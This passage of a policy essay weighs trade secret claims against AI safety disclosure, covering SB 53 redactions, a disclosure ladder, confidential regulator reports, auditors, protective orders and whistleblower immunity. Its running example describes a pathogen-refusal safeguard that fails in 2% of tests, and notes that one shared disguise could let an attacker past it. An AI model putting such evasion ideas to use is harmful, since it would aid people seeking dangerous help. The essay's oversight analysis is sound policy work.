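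The objection to trade secret exemptions is that each company judges its own claim, and redaction hides what an outsider would need to check it. Under *Monsanto*, embarrassment and lost sales are not trade secret losses, but a developer that redacts a passage to avoid them can still claim to be protecting a trade secret. METR could check Anthropic's redactions because Anthropic let it read the full text, which SB 53 doesn't require any company to do.

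SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to give reasons for their redactions. Readers who see that a developer removed "two pages on monitoring methods, to protect trade secrets" at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But the developer can shorten even that explanation if the full version would reveal too much. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and could presumably demand the full text in an investigation. If the chance of being caught and losing in court were 10%, the expected fine for an unjustified redaction would be at most $100,000. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so an expected fine of that size would deter few of them.

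Legislators could let an official review each trade secret claim, as earlier laws have done. Under the pesticide law of 1972, companies marked their own secrets, but the EPA could disagree. If it did, it had to warn the company before releasing the data, and the company had 30 days to go to court. A state would need time for such reviews, and staff who understand AI well enough to recognise a real secret.

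An official who rejects a false trade secret claim takes no property, because the information was never a trade secret. But if the official can also publish genuine secrets in the public interest, as in Oregon, the company can again bring a takings claim.

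## Ways to disclose without telling rivals

Redaction is one way to disclose a risk without helping rivals, but it sometimes removes too much. Hattingh describes the hard case of a new safety test that a competitor could copy after learning only its basic idea. The developer could then have grounds to redact the whole procedure.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help in making a pathogen. The developer runs 2,000 tests, and the safeguard fails in 40 (2%). Each test is a variation on a training example, and the tests follow the order in which the developer taught the model to refuse. A rival that read the test method could therefore work out the training method.

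A safeguard's failure rate alone would be of little use to a rival or an attacker. A list of the requests that got past the safeguard would help an attacker until the developer fixed it, and the test method would help a rival.

Overseers need more than the failure rate. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). But the failure rate would also be 2% if all 40 failures came from one way of disguising a request, and an attacker who knew that disguise might succeed immediately.

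### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder with four levels of release for safety research.

| Level | What the developer releases | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure and overall results | Everything, including the test method |
| L1: public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details, plus a logged reason for the redaction | The 2% rate and the number of tests |
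| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the tests | The test method and the failed requests |
| L3: delayed release | A notice and a reason now, the material later | The test method, once the risk of releasing it has fallen |

A developer can combine levels of disclosure, for example by publishing the failure rate now and the method next year. Navaie compares this to medicine, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison works for the failure rate but less well for the test method, because the document that would convince a sceptic would also reveal the secret.

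Navaie proposes that a committee, including someone independent of the study, approve each restriction made on safety grounds. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether partial release would work, which level of the ladder applies and when to reconsider. Its members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee. The ladder also covers commercial secrets, but the committee's questions are about misuse, so answering them would not settle whether a training method deserves protection from rivals.

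### Confidential reports to a regulator

The developer could send a regulator the failure rate, the failed requests and the test method. The regulator's legal duty of confidence, its security measures and exemptions from public records laws would keep the report from rivals. In Ding's model of a race, a confidential channel like this also makes rivals less likely to speed up.

The public learns only what the regulator decides to reveal. The regulator might announce that it has ordered a repair, or say nothing. It could also warn other developers about the disguise without naming the company that found it.

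The report may be too vague to help. Charnock and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, but does not specify what information about the models the summaries must contain. A developer might write that a safeguard "occasionally" fails and leave out the 2% failure rate. Even with the full report, officials may lack the expertise to see that the tests were too easy. A regulator that holds many companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves.

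Companies may resist confidential reporting with arguments that apply only to publication. A post on Oxford Law Blogs criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish between confidential reporting and publication. Margoni and King (2026) view the Act more favourably in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*. On their reading, regulators, businesses that build on a model and the public each receive a different amount of detail, and the duty of confidence limits what officials may pass on without reducing what the company must give them.

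They also draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority or court to weigh each claim against the other person's rights. If the same approach applies to AI models, the developer could not withhold its test method from officials merely by calling it a trade secret.

### Auditors under confidentiality terms

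An auditor can rerun the tests, question staff and try other disguises. A confidentiality agreement bars the auditor from revealing the method, and the developer can have the auditor work on company computers so that no copy leaves the building.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

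A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. An unpaid auditor still needs the developer's permission to return. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge disputed trade secret claims. A regulator could reduce these conflicts of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers. An auditor that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

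Control of the final text matters as much as access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, although it did not. A veto makes even favourable reports less convincing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose half of all safeguards are sound, and an auditor approves 95% of sound ones and 20% of unsound ones. When a reader sees an approval, the probability that the safeguard is sound is

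(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%.

If the developer can instead commission three independent audits and publish only a favourable one, an unsound safeguard gets at least one approval 49% of the time, and the probability that an approved safeguard is sound falls to 67%. Developers could remove doubt about withheld audits by announcing every audit before it starts.

Readers learn little from a summary that calls a safeguard "largely effective". A better summary would give the 2% failure rate and the number of tests, state whether the failures had a common cause, and list what the developer had removed. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement that the tests were hard enough.

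### Delayed publication

The developer could publish the failure rate now, the failed requests after fixing the safeguard, and the test method once it no longer gives the developer a lead. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving details of how an internal model relates to public ones to auditors and regulators first, then to the public after a short delay.

Delaying publication of a training method keeps it from outsiders in the meantime, so only the ordinary risk of leaks remains. If rivals would find the method themselves within eight months, the developer loses nothing by publishing it after eight months. But nobody knows in advance how long rivals will take, and the developer has a reason to choose a late date. It may also keep postponing publication, so Navaie would require a date or condition for reconsidering each restriction.

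Delayed disclosure alone works poorly for oversight, because customers may have stopped using the model by the time anyone can check the tests. It helps research more, as the results of the delayed-sharing group in the programming contest suggest.

### Release to vetted researchers

A developer could give the test method to 20 outside researchers who promise to keep it confidential. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to share data similarly with vetted researchers.

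These researchers could repeat the tests and look for weaknesses that the developer missed. Such checks seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The sample is small, and only one person assessed it.

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 researchers has an independent 1% chance of revealing the method, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With three auditors who each carry the same risk, it would be about 3%.

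The arrangement also fails if the developer admits only friendly researchers or forbids them to publish criticism. The public should at least learn whether the researchers confirmed the 2% figure. They can use the method in their own thinking but may be unable to publish work that builds on it. A researcher who later joins a rival could face a lawsuit.

### Protective orders in court

A protective order is a judge's instruction that limits who may read evidence in a case and how they may use it. For example, a judge might let outside experts, but not a rival's engineers, read a company's test method. The judge can punish anyone who disobeys. In federal trade secret cases, section 1835 of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter requires courts to take the steps needed to keep the secrets confidential.

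Suppose a criminal gets past the safeguard and a victim sues the developer. The victim's expert wants to see the test method in order to show that the developer should have known about the weakness. A protective order would let the expert read it without revealing it to rivals, but the judge would first have to grant access.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that many litigants never reach that stage. They describe a "Catch-22" in which litigants must explain why the hidden evidence matters, which they cannot do without seeing it. The company can also object that the evidence is a trade secret, that producing it would cost too much, or that a general description is enough.

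They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In a Californian case, for example, the court thought published descriptions of the method were sufficient.

A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defence had pointed to FST, a similar program whose code contained an undocumented design choice that could overstate a suspect's guilt. Experts could examine FST's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. If their findings had stayed under seal, the defence in *Pickett* could not have used them.

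These were criminal cases about DNA software, so the refusal rate is a weak guide to lawsuits against frontier developers, though the Catch-22 applies to any closed system.

Cen and colleagues suggest that courts can often substitute one kind of access for another. For example, the victim's expert could show that the safeguard fails by sending new requests to an archived copy of the model, without learning how the developer trained it. This would work only if the developer had kept that version. To show what the company knew, the expert would still need its internal test report.

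The public learns only what comes out in open court or in the judgment. Cen and colleagues report that when court-ordered disclosure has revealed clear flaws in a system, the case has often settled. The victim may then receive compensation while other users never hear about the 2%.

### Protected reports by employees

An employee can report the finding even if the developer wants to hide it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for such reports. According to the law firm Troutman, Congress added the immunity to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers by "threatening them with a lawsuit for trade secret theft".

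The immunity, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. They are not liable under any federal or state trade secret law if they disclose a secret

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
- in a document that they file with a court under seal.

A person who sues an employer for retaliation can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file it under seal and disclose it only as the court orders. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover additional damages or lawyers' fees from employees they failed to notify.

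The immunity does not cover disclosure to a journalist, the public or an evaluator such as METR, and its wording does not include foreign officials, such as those at the EU's AI Office. It does not excuse an employee for breaking into files. It also refers only to trade secret law, so it doesn't expressly stop an employer from suing for breach of contract or firing the employee.

The largest gap is that the employee must suspect a violation of law. Suppose the developer in the example has publicly claimed that its safeguard never fails. An employee who knows about the 40 failures could reasonably suspect a breach of SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and could take the test report to an official. If the developer has said nothing about the failure rate and no law requires it to disclose the rate, the immunity may not apply.

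Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

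California has partly closed the gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

Large frontier developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. According to CalMatters, an employee who wins a lawsuit under these rules can recover lawyers' fees.

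SB 53's wider protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The governor's expert group had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that bargaining with industry left protection hard to get. An engineer in another role who saw the test results would have to rely on the general law and suspect something illegal. Even a safety employee might struggle to show that a 2% failure rate is a "specific and substantial danger".

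Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who was fired within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused the executive of discriminating against a colleague, which the executive denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may keep quiet.

### Why oversight gains more than research

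The table compares the six arrangements for the 2% finding. The ratings are judgements based on that example, because nobody seems to have compared all six in practice.

| Arrangement | Protection of secrets | Usefulness for oversight | Benefit to other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | High if the regulator is secure | High if officials understand the tests | Very low |
| Auditor | High | High if the auditor is independent and can publish its conclusions | Low |
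| Delayed publication | High until release, then none | Low at first | High, but late |
| Vetted researchers | Medium, and lower with each recipient | Medium to high | Medium for those chosen, low for others |
| Protective order | High | Low until somebody sues | Very low |
| Employee report | High if the employee uses a protected channel | High if the company is hiding something | Very low |

Most of these arrangements help overseers much more than researchers. An overseer can use the method in private and then require a repair, which benefits the public even though the method stays secret. Researchers need the method itself and permission to build on it.

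Suppose ten other laboratories would each spend $2 million developing a similar test. A confidential report to a regulator saves them nothing, and sharing the method with two of them saves at most $4 million. Immediate publication could save all $20 million. Publication after a year would save $10 million if half the laboratories had built their own test by then and the rest had not started.

### Exceptions in the public interest

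Some scholars want the law to override trade secrecy when the public has a strong enough reason to know. Kilic argues that trade secrets should have exceptions, as patents and copyrights do. American courts sometimes consider the public interest in trade secret cases, but no law lists which interests count. Kilic considers Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive a better model because it protects free expression, the exposure of misconduct and other legitimate interests, although its meaning is still uncertain.

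Kilic also discusses two ideas scholars have borrowed from copyright. Under "trade secret fair use", a court would consider why someone used the secret, how much it harmed the owner and whether a reasonable royalty would be enough. Under "thin" trade secrecy, a strong public interest would outweigh the protection of a secret with little economic or creative value. A court might treat the 2% figure as a thin secret, but probably not the training method.

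Hattingh has drafted an exception for AI safety laws that would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if, without it, the public would not be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's plans for managing them. The state could challenge a redaction, and the developer could propose another way to inform the public. Hattingh wants legislators to adopt the exception early, before companies come to expect secrecy, which would strengthen their takings claims.

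Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, argue that broad exceptions are likely to be uncertain, cover too much and work badly. They expect better results from involving third parties in disclosure and from institutions that act as stewards of the public interest.

The example supports their concern. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the public needs the test method to interpret the 2% figure. If a court decided that it did, rivals would learn the training method too. If nobody challenged the redaction, the exception would achieve nothing. An auditor could avoid both problems by examining the test method and publishing a conclusion.

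Keller and Aplin make a legal argument, however, and do not measure how either approach performs. Third parties also need a right of access, because otherwise a developer can turn them away or choose only those it likes. Buccafusco and colleagues observe that it is hard to judge whether a secret deserves protection without seeing it. An exception therefore also needs a trusted party to examine the secret.

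Margoni and King's proposal combines the two approaches. A company would have to prove that it needs secrecy, and an authority would decide, record its reasons and require as much disclosure as possible. In the example, the authority could make the developer publish the failure rate immediately, describe the disguise after fixing the safeguard and show the test method only to an auditor.
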